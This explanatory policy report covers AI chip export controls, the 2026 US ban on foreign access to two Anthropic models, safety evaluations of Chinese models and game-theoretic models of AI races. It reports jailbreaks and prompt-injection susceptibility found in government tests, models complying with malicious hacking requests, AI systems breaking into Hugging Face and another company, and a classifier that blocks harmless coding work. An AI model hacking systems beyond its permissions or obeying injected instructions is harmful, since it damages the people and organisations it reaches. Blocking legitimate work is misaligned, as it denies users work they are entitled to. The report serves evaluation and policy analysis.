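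Huawei's research spending grew by about 27 per cent a year between 2013 and 2018, but by only about 10 per cent a year over the next six years, so the later increase does not look like a strong reaction. Huawei might have spent even more on research if it had kept its foreign phone sales. It might also have spent less on chip research, since it could have gone on buying chips.

Economists usually measure the effect of controls by comparing companies on the Entity List with similar unlisted ones. If listed companies go from 100 patents a year to 130 and unlisted ones from 100 to 120, the estimated effect of listing is 10 extra patents a year. This estimate is reliable only if the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. But the Chinese government tends to subsidise companies that the US blacklists, so subsidies may explain some of the difference. Unlisted companies may also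 do more research because they expect to be listed next, which would make the estimate too low.

Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison for American suppliers in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*. Suppliers whose Chinese customers came under controls also dropped other Chinese customers, so the exclusion spread to companies that the controls did not cover. The suppliers lost about $130 billion in stock market value, and their profits and employment fell.

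Han, Jiang and Mei's *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* measures how much American and Chinese patents draw on each other. The 2021 version found that greater separation in a technology went with more Chinese patents but lower productivity and market value among Chinese firms. More patents can mean that engineers are reinventing things they used to buy. The data end before the 2022 controls, and AI developers such as DeepSeek are private companies that don't publish their research budgets.

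China has also restricted exports. In 2010 it cut exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. In *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025) compared industries that rely heavily on rare earths with industries that don't, and found that patents and exports rose outside China in the industries that do. Companies that lose an input seem to invent ways to use less of it, at least when they have the skills and money.

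### Two readings of DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model. DeepSeek said the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, had cost about $5.6 million on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. That figure excluded staff, earlier experiments and the price of the chips. The H800 was one of the slower versions of its chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023.

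The controls may have pushed Chinese developers to become more efficient. The H800's connections to other chips were less than half as fast as the H100's, so DeepSeek's engineers reserved part of each chip for moving data and scheduled calculations to run during the transfers. They also stored many numbers in 8 bits where other developers used 16, and designed V3 to use only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each word or part of a word. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) wrote in late 2025 that a growing number of Chinese companies were developing leading open-weight models. Gomes argues that R1 proves controls alone cannot stop Chinese developers from building capable models.

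The other reading is that DeepSeek would have gone further with more chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his main problem was the chip ban rather than money. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei chips, failed, and returned to Nvidia's. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that training costs were falling quickly everywhere and that V3 roughly fit that trend. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and favours strict controls, but American developers without a chip shortage were indeed cutting costs too.

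The most obvious evidence is the gap between American and Chinese models. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June 2026, matched an American model from December 2025, which implies a gap of about six months. Epoch AI calculates that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

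The gap looks very small on other measures. Caixin Global (2026) reported Stanford's estimate of 2.7 per cent, and *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6 per cent for June. Percentages can understate the gap because many tests are now too easy. On one mathematics test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. But on CAISI's private test of rewriting software in another programming language, which DeepSeek could not have trained on, DeepSeek scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On CAISI's overall scale, GPT-5.5 had about 14 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task.

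A seven-month gap is smaller than China's chip shortage would suggest. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, if Chinese developers had a tenth as much compute as their American rivals and nothing else differed, they would be about a year and a half behind. In that case, other factors have reduced the gap by nearly a year.

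Efficiency is one possible explanation, but CAISI's tests suggest a modest advantage. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. Smuggled and rented chips probably also helped, as did following other developers, since a developer that knows what works can skip many failed experiments.

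Another possible explanation is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of using about 24,000 fake accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Both accusers have reasons to minimise Chinese achievements, and distillation can't explain DeepSeek's methods for coping with slow connections. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why a later Chinese model, Kimi K3, did relatively badly at hacking. American companies try to block dangerous answers about hacking, so developers may have fewer of them to copy.

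The evidence partly supports both readings. The chip shortage made some kinds of efficiency more valuable and brought customers to Huawei and Cambricon, but it probably also kept Chinese models further behind the frontier than they would otherwise have been. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap could grow to nine months as American companies crack down on distillation and export controls take effect. A wider gap after the November rule would support the reading that the controls hold Chinese models back. If the gap stays at about seven months while Chinese developers lose access to rented chips, efficiency deserves more of the credit for their progress.

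China also wanted to make its own chips long before 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and its 2015 *Made in China 2025* plan aimed at much greater self-reliance. China became a leader in batteries and solar panels without being shut out in a comparable way.

### The space station comparison

People who think exclusion backfires often mention China's space station. The United States kept China out of the International Space Station, and since 2011 the Wolf Amendment has barred NASA from working directly with China without special permission. China launched the first module of its own station, Tiangong, in 2021 and completed the basic structure the next year.

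But in 1992, before the International Space Station existed, Chinese leaders approved a plan whose last stage was a space station, so exclusion doesn't explain why they started the project. It probably made the project more important to them and left China in full control of it.

China's space agency has been more careful with its own crew than with people under its falling rockets. Each launch of Tiangong's three modules left a rocket stage of about 20 tonnes to fall back to Earth without control, and NASA's head criticised China for this. When debris damaged a crew's return capsule in November 2025, China delayed the landing, brought the astronauts home in another capsule and sent up an uncrewed replacement. The stages fell without control because of the rocket's design, and there is no clear evidence that exclusion led China to choose that design.

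### Did the excluded developers do less safety work?

Low safety standards among Chinese developers would show that exclusion causes recklessness only if those developers would have done more safety work had they been able to buy chips freely.

CAISI reported the earliest government tests of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a version of R1 complied with 94 per cent of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Programs that used R1 to carry out tasks were also about 12 times as likely as those using American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

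GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, did better nine months later. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used publicly known tricks, and none of the publicly known attacks CAISI tried could hijack it. It still answered more of the sensitive biology questions than American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models. It also never refused in ten tests that asked it to build working software attacks but gave no openly criminal purpose. The tests and companies differ, so the comparison doesn't show a clean trend. But a Chinese model with better safeguards after nearly four years of controls is surprising if exclusion steadily lowered safety standards.

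Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is the most capable Chinese model that either UK AISI or CAISI has publicly examined. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026), it took over a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of its 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test of 41 browser flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best American models did so in about 20 cases.

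Kimi K3 attempted these attacks despite its safeguards, and Moonshot later released the model's weights under its own licence, as TechInformed reports. The assessment can't show that American safeguards would have done better, because the testers switched off the American companies' outer safeguards to measure what the models could do. The GLM-5.2 tests allow a better comparison, because CAISI ran its safety tests on American models as the public receives them.

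Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Moonshot's release notes warned users that Kimi K3 might make unexpected decisions when instructions were ambiguous, and advised them to set explicit limits.

Chinese AI developers have made voluntary safety commitments. Zhipu (now Z.ai) signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, and 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a Chinese set of commitments that December. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework that defines levels of risk at which developers should add safeguards or stop. But the major Chinese companies have published much less than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind about what they would do if a model became dangerous.

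The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asks outside experts to grade companies on their safety practices. The scale works like American school grades, where 2 is a C and 1 is a D. The results for December 2025 were:

| Company | Country | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | 2.08 |
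| xAI | United States | 1.17 |
| Z.ai | China | 1.12 |
| Meta | United States | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek | China | 1.02 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.98 |

All three Chinese companies scored far below the top three American ones, but almost the same as xAI and Meta, which could buy as many chips as they could afford. The gap between Anthropic and Meta (1.57 points) is much larger than the gap between the average American and the average Chinese company (0.83), so something other than exclusion can produce low scores. The grades depend heavily on what graders can find in companies' published documents, which may lower the scores of Chinese companies that deal with regulators privately.

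### What Chinese law requires

Chinese developers face legal requirements that American developers did not face when they started. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to protect users' data and keep illegal content out of their systems' answers. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the government. More than 300 services had registered by the end of 2024.

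A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 kinds of risk and explains how to test for them. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of sampled answers must be acceptable. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them.

Many of these questions concern politics, such as threats to socialist values or national unity. A developer can spend months on such work without making its model any less useful for hacking or poisoning someone. The registration rules also apply only to services for people in China, so they do little to prevent misuse by someone in Brazil who downloads the weights. A revised government framework from September 2025 covers loss of control and help with biological and chemical weapons, but it is nonbinding guidance.

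The rules are evidence against a simple race to the bottom, because China imposed them ten months after the first chip controls, when its companies were anxious to catch up with ChatGPT. But officials softened the draft, so economic pressure had some effect. Like the space agency, Chinese officials seem strictest about the harms that matter most to their own government.

### Open weights are a business choice

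Chinese models are easier to misuse in large part because their developers release the weights. The UK AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer then loses most of its means of preventing misuse. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, but the testers got around the refusals by asking again.

These problems would be the same for an American open-weight model. Chinese companies also began releasing weights before the controls. Zhipu published GLM-130B, a large model, in August 2022, two months before the first BIS rule. Meta, which faced no exclusion, became the best-known publisher of open-weight models.

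A trailing company has good commercial reasons to release its weights. Outside developers improve the model, engineers want to work on it, and customers who distrust a Chinese company's servers can run it on their own. Low prices also attract customers. UK AISI estimated that one long hacking test cost about $85 with a leading American model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The House Homeland Security Committee concludes that the Chinese government also supports open-weight models, to make other countries depend on them.

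The export controls could still have encouraged Chinese companies to release their models' weights. A company that can't get enough chips will struggle to serve millions of customers, but if it releases the weights, customers can run the model on chips they find themselves. If the controls did push companies towards open release, they indirectly made misuse easier without making any developer more careless. This would be easy to test if Chinese companies became less open as they gained chips, but nobody has yet separated the effect of chip shortages from the companies' wish to win customers.

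Open release also doesn't force a company to skip safety work. Before OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025, it trained a version to be dangerous to find out how much it could help a criminal. Moonshot and DeepSeek could run the same test, whatever chips they can buy. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall says the popularity of the Chinese models shows the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer, and those limits apply to every country's open-weight models.

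### American developers race without being excluded

The leading American companies have the best access to chips, money and customers in the world, and they also cut corners on safety under pressure. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days. That month OpenAI revised its safety policy so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without similar safeguards. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without the safety report that usually accompanies such launches, and published one only the following month.

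The two best-known containment failures of 2026 were also American. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and Meta disclosed in August that its AI had hacked another company. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) treats the Hugging Face incident as more important than that week's argument between Washington and Beijing over whose models other countries should use. American companies disclose more, which may explain why their failures are better known.

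If fear of losing to a rival is the main cause of recklessness, chip sales to China might not make anyone more careful. Chinese developers would still compete with one another and with American companies, but with more compute, and the American companies would see them catching up. More sales would also give China little reason to stop building its own chip supply as long as it expects the United States to cut it off again.

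The delay has some value for safety. UK AISI found that open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the overall gap has been about four months since January 2026. This gap gives banks and hospitals time to use closed models to find and fix security weaknesses before criminals can download similar models. If unrestricted access to chips had cut a six-month gap to three, defenders would have had half as long to prepare, even if Chinese developers had carefully trained their models to refuse harmful requests.

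## The June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from two frontier models

One evening in June 2026, the US government barred all foreigners, including citizens of its closest allies, from two frontier models. It lifted the ban 18 days later. The US chip controls, by contrast, targeted a rival and changed over four years. Allied politicians complained loudly about the ban, talked about building their own AI and asked for guaranteed access. There is no sign that anyone responded with misuse or lower safety standards, though 18 days is too short to rule that out.

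### From launch to ban and back

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards blocked hacking and sensitive questions about biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing security flaws.

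| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for any foreigner's access; Anthropic withdraws both models from everyone |
| 26 June | The department lets selected US organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

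The order arrived at 5:21 pm on a Friday. It covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for Americans too. Older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

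Some foreign institutions waited longer than 18 days for access. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that on 30 June the company was still negotiating with the government over Mythos 5 for its international Glasswing partners.

### A disputed danger

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks.

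Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter also gave as a reason his fear that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models (Reuters, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one person who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had already used Mythos.

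Anthropic replied that the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do that too. Anthropic was judging its own product, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position.

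*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military uses of its models, so some observers suspected the order was punishment. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks export law could plausibly cover a model's weights, but doubts that it covers foreigners who use a model on an American company's servers.

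The settlement did not make the rules clearer. Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) points out that the government never published a standard for what triggered the ban or what ended it. Foreign governments therefore can't tell what would cause another ban.

### What the ban can test

The ban was a natural experiment in sudden exclusion. Countries such as Canada and India had done nothing to provoke it, so reverse causation is not a concern in their case. But we can learn little from it about China and Russia, the countries that worried Lutnick most, because Anthropic did not serve them before the order and they lost no official access.

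The exclusion was also milder than the headlines suggested. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few users depended on it, and everyone could go back to models that had been the best available a week earlier. Because Americans lost access too, a software company in Lyon was no worse off than a competitor in Chicago.

Foreigners mainly lost confidence in their future access. In Copeland's theory, losing that confidence is dangerous only when a state relies heavily on what it expects to lose, and no state relied on Fable 5 as heavily as Japan relied on American oil.

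### What governments said and what they did

Most of the politicians who reacted in public talked about dependence. *'Wake-up call'* (Rennolds, 2026) quotes seven of them, from France, Britain and the Netherlands. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, called AI an infrastructure "that others can unplug". Geert Wilders, the Dutch far-right leader, wanted access to Fable 5 back and urged the Netherlands to speed up work on its own models.

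None of the seven proposed retaliation. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, came closest to supporting the prediction that exclusion makes countries careless when he complained that Britain's "emphasis on safety not opportunity" had helped to cut it off from the future. This was one politician's comment, but if many governments came to the same view, being shut out could lead them to relax their safety rules.

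Governments themselves mostly tried to get access back:

- **France:** President Emmanuel Macron called the American reaction "strictly nationalist", according to the Grenada Chronicle. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that he led talks on 17 June with other G7 leaders and AI executives about supplying advanced models through "trusted partners".
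- **The EU:** The European Commission began to assess the practical effects, and its spokesman said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.
- **Canada:** The government had gained access to Mythos only that month. Rieger (2026), in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI*, describes calls for middle powers to secure guaranteed access to foreign models.
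- **India:** Officials raised the issue at a Washington summit of Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains. S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's technology ministry, said the Americans had assured him that they would not cut off technology once they had provided it, as Seth (2026), in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*, reports.

India's assurance is the most concrete concession any of these governments obtained. But Krishnan described it as "an understanding", and it covers only technology India already has, so the United States could still withhold the next model.

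Money or projects that resulted from the order are much harder to find. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) describes a fund of $5 billion a year that has been proposed in India but not budgeted. Before the order, the EU had already announced a €200 billion AI investment programme, in February 2025, and Britain had launched a £500 million one for domestic AI firms, in April 2026. Britain also published a £1.1 billion hardware plan in June, but work on it probably began before the order, since governments rarely prepare such plans in a few weeks. Winter-Levy, whose survey of middle powers discusses the ban, found that many had still made no serious move.

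Customers' contracts may not have changed much either. In August Woodward and Rogoyski were still advising governments to seek notice periods and transition terms from AI suppliers "where these can be obtained".

The absence of large projects after six months is only weak evidence that governments will do nothing, because such projects take time. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the ban with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made civilian GPS signals less accurate until 2000 and kept the power to deny them in a crisis. Europe, though an ally, built its own system, Galileo, at great expense, and it began offering services only in December 2016.

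### Did customers switch to Chinese models?

Chinese developers quickly used the ban in their marketing. Z.ai, which had just released its open-weight model GLM-5.2, wrote that no one should be able to withdraw frontier AI "at any moment". Its shares rose by more than 30 per cent on the first trading day after the ban, according to *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026).

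Investors may have been reacting to the new model as much as to the ban, and Z.ai's shares had already risen more than 800 per cent since January. Chinese models also held the top four places on OpenRouter, a platform where developers choose between AI models, in the week that ended two days after the order, but price is a more obvious reason than the ban. A million tokens (short pieces of text) of output cost $3.48 from DeepSeek V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5, about 14 times as much.

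CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers, some of them Chinese. That is plausible, but CEPA doesn't say how many customers have switched. To separate the ban's effect from that of price, researchers would need to compare foreign and American customers before and after June, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

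Some looked for alternatives outside China. Japan suggested it might ask OpenAI for help with cyber defence, which would leave it dependent on another American company. In South Korea, the founder of the AI start-up Upstage called for as much self-reliance as possible.

### Effects on misuse and safety

No known attack has a plausible link to the ban. Someone who wanted to misuse AI could still use Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or an open-weight model. Moonshot released the weakly safeguarded Kimi K3 on 16 July, but a model of that size takes months to develop, so the mid-June ban can't have influenced it much.

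Anthropic also tightened its safeguards. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, and began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. It did all this under pressure, as a developer that wanted its product back, so these changes are not evidence of how excluded countries behave.

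The ban may also have affected safety in less visible ways. The Center for Data Innovation warns that companies may cooperate less if they lose their products after cooperating over weaknesses. A ban on public use also doesn't stop a company from developing its next model. *The Once and Future Fable 4* argues that the ban probably speeds up development slightly by freeing resources, and quotes a report that a more capable version of Mythos had finished training.

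The order most directly excluded foreign-born researchers, since it barred them from using their own employer's models. Rozenshtein notes that it might have kept out some of the staff needed to fix the problem. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that many Chinese-born researchers would leave American companies for China. The government exempted Anthropic's foreign staff two weeks later, and there is no clear evidence of the departures Marcus predicted.

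### Could other countries build their own?

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence. Attackers can misuse ordinary accounts or download open-weight models. Defenders need comparable tools, but the United States can take the best ones away within a day. A country could therefore face AI-assisted attacks without the best AI to help stop them.

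Some evidence suggests that AI tools matter for both cyberattack and defence. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that over 18 months the best public models went from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it, at a cost of about £65 an attempt. For defence, Mythos had found 23,019 security issues, 6,202 of them serious or critical, according to InfoQ (2026).

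But most successful attacks still exploit basic weaknesses, so Woodward and Rogoyski think a poor country would get more protection from fixing those than from training a model. Fable 5's safeguards also block a good deal of defensive security work, so most foreign users lost little protection in June, though the Glasswing partners lost more.

The obvious remedy is for a country to train its own frontier model, which Woodward and Rogoyski consider unrealistic for almost every state. They give these rough costs:

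| What a government might buy | Cost |
|---|---|
| Training programme for a frontier model, 2026 | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Training programme for a frontier model, late 2027 | $1–3 billion |
| Cluster of 100,000 AI chips | $3–5 billion |
| AI data centre using one gigawatt of power | Almost $40 billion |
| Domestic computers to run existing models for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
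| Adapting an open-weight model to a national language | Less than $10 million |

Many governments can afford one training run. India's proposed fund, for example, could pay for a 100,000-chip cluster every year. Keeping up with the leading developers is harder. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of a frontier training run has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If a leading model cost $50 million to train in 2023, its 2026 successor would cost about $690 million at the slower rate and $2.1 billion at the faster one. Their own figure for 2026 fits the slower rate better, so the gap may be widening more slowly than the faster estimate implies.

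The gap in computing power is still enormous. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the centre of Britain's public AI programme, draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 130 to 180. The EU plans four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each, which together would have fewer chips than the 550,000 at one of the sites run by SpaceX's AI business, though the EU could at least afford to build more.

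China has stayed close to the AI frontier with far less compute than the United States, but another country could not match China's engineers and chipmakers with money alone.

A fallback is much cheaper. Better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $50 million in 2023 would cost about $2.2 million in 2026, even if chips had not improved. A government can also run someone else's model. Moonshot recommends using at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $2 million, before servers and electricity. Such a system would be weaker than the best American models, but no foreign government could switch it off.

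Building AI at home doesn't necessarily end a country's dependence on others, either. About 70 per cent of the national AI projects in one index involve a foreign partner, usually an American one. The United Arab Emirates has put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, but it accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China to get chips.

If Woodward and Rogoyski are right about the costs, most excluded states couldn't build a frontier model, recklessly or otherwise. They are more likely to bargain for access or to run open-weight models, which carry the usual misuse risks.

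### Was a short ban worth it?

The best argument for the ban is that some access is dangerous, regardless of how foreigners feel about losing it. Anthropic had said that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. If someone found a new way around the model's safeguards, a pause of a few weeks could let engineers fix the flaw before an attacker used it.

Such a pause can easily be worth its direct cost. For example, if losing the models for 18 days cost users $200 million, and the jailbreak had a 1 per cent chance of helping someone cause $50 billion of damage in that time, the pause would prevent $500 million of expected damage. But the pause would prevent almost none of that damage if attackers could get the same help from GPT-5.5, as Anthropic's tests suggest. The government may have had better evidence, such as proof that a China-linked group had used Mythos, but it has not published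 any.

The pause also took tools away from defenders for roughly a tenth of the four to seven months they have before open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones at hacking. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading, and that the United States should regulate AI at home instead.

A narrower order could have kept much of the benefit. Anthropic couldn't sort millions of Fable 5 users by nationality, but it knew which organisations had Mythos 5. The government could have exempted allied cyber defenders on 12 June, much as it exempted selected American organisations two weeks later.

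## Proposals to share AI's benefits

The governments that lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 mostly wanted guarantees about future models. Advocates of benefit sharing want the countries and companies that lead in AI to give others some of their chips, models or profits. Formal models of AI races suggest that sharing income makes a race safer, while sharing capability often makes it more dangerous. In 2026, governments offered mainly technology and very little income.

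### Inputs, systems or income

Dennis and colleagues group the options for sharing AI's benefits by what they transfer. The choice matters because the options differ in how they affect people's motives and means to misuse AI or develop it recklessly.

| What others receive | Effect on motive | Effect on means |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as compute, data and training | Meets the wish for independence, but may draw new developers into a race | Largest increase |
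| AI systems | Less reason to build a rival system or use unmonitored tools, though dependence remains | Small if the provider hosts the system and can withdraw it, larger if it hands over the weights |
| Income | Makes it less costly to lose a race, but gives no say over the technology | Smallest increase, unless the money buys chips |

When sharing inputs to AI development, it matters a lot whether the provider can take them back. A cloud company can stop renting out computing time at any time and can check what kind of work a customer is running, but nobody can take back a training course or a published method. One input may also be of little use without the others. By one count, only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India stayed there in 2022, so a country that trains engineers but has no chips for them may mostly be training staff for American companies.

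Many people can't afford the best AI systems. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which over a year came to at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. Dennis and colleagues suggested charging less in poorer countries, as Netflix does, but warned that customers elsewhere could disguise their location to get the lower price. OpenAI began selling a cheaper plan in India that August, for 399 rupees (about $4.50) a month. Lower prices give honest users less reason to turn to smuggled or unmonitored tools, but they don't dissuade people who want to commit fraud.

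Income from AI could be shared through direct payments to households, foreign aid, or an international fund that owns shares in AI companies. Such a fund would pay out the most when AI companies were earning the most, which is probably also when AI would be putting the most people out of work. Colombia's experience with oil revenue suggests that payments to households are safer than one large transfer to a weak government.

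### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show why the difference between income and capability matters. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI works without causing a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

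In Armstrong and his colleagues' model, a team that wins without a disaster gets a prize worth 1, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. If a rival wins safely, the other teams get 1 − *e*, where *e*, called enmity, is the share of the prize they lose by not winning. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader's choice of safety follows in four steps:

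1. If the laggard accepts defeat, it can expect (1 − *e*) × *s*, because the leader's AI works with probability *s*.
2. To overtake, the laggard has to make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It can then expect almost *s* − Δ.
3. Overtaking therefore pays if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*) × *s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.
4. The leader chooses the highest level of safety at which the laggard has no reason to overtake:

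**s = Δ ÷ e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e**

The table gives four examples.

| What the leader shares | Gap (Δ) | Cost of losing (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Income | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Income and capability | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Capability alone, with no effect on e | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |

Sharing income makes defeat easier to bear, so the leader can be more careful. Sharing capability, however, brings the laggard closer, and the leader cuts safety to stay ahead. In the third row, where both are shared, this cancels most of the improvement. In general, sharing helps if it reduces *e* by a larger proportion than it reduces Δ. Armstrong and his colleagues list shared technology among the ways to reduce enmity, so transferring technology could help if it built enough trust.

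New competitors also increase the danger. If teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and *e* is 1, the paper's formula gives an average chance of disaster of 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. If sharing AI's benefits reduces *e* to 0.4, the two-team figure falls to 35 per cent. But if the sharing also helps three more teams to enter, the chance rises to 60 per cent, reversing most of that reduction.

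### When helping a laggard makes a race safer

The effect of capability is more complicated in a later model, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). Two states gradually learn about a risky technology, and in each period they can wait or deploy a version of it. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the two states alike. Waiting makes any given version safer, but the rival may deploy first.

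In this model, the most dangerous laggard hates to lose and is only somewhat behind. It deploys its best version before it understands it because it doubts it will get another chance. If it catches up, it can match its old performance with a safer design, which lowers the shared risk. A laggard that is far behind, or that only mildly dislikes its rival, waits, so helping it catch up makes the race more dangerous.

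In both models, making defeat less damaging helps, or at least does no harm, but the models can give different results for narrowing the gap. Technology transfer might calm a hostile government that is already close to the frontier, though a leading state would be least willing to help such a government. Transfer to a state that is too weak to race would be a bad idea, and most countries that lack AI are too weak to race.

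*Safety Not Guaranteed* also identifies a problem with sharing safety research. If a technology becomes only slightly safer, states that had held back may decide to deploy it, which can raise the total risk. Larger safety improvements do not have this problem.

A third model suggests that sharing capability completely might be better than sharing half of it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers three companies as AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months when the companies race and 69 months under a common limit on research. If every company published its findings immediately, they would slow to the same careful pace without a limit, because none could get ahead.

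In *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong and his colleagues, two equal teams choose no safety at all, because a team that cuts corners finishes first and keeps the prize. Gan's conclusion differs because, in Gan's ideal case, a team's rivals get its discoveries the same day. Gan acknowledges that real companies publish late and keep their best methods private, so ordinary open release is probably closer to Armstrong's model.

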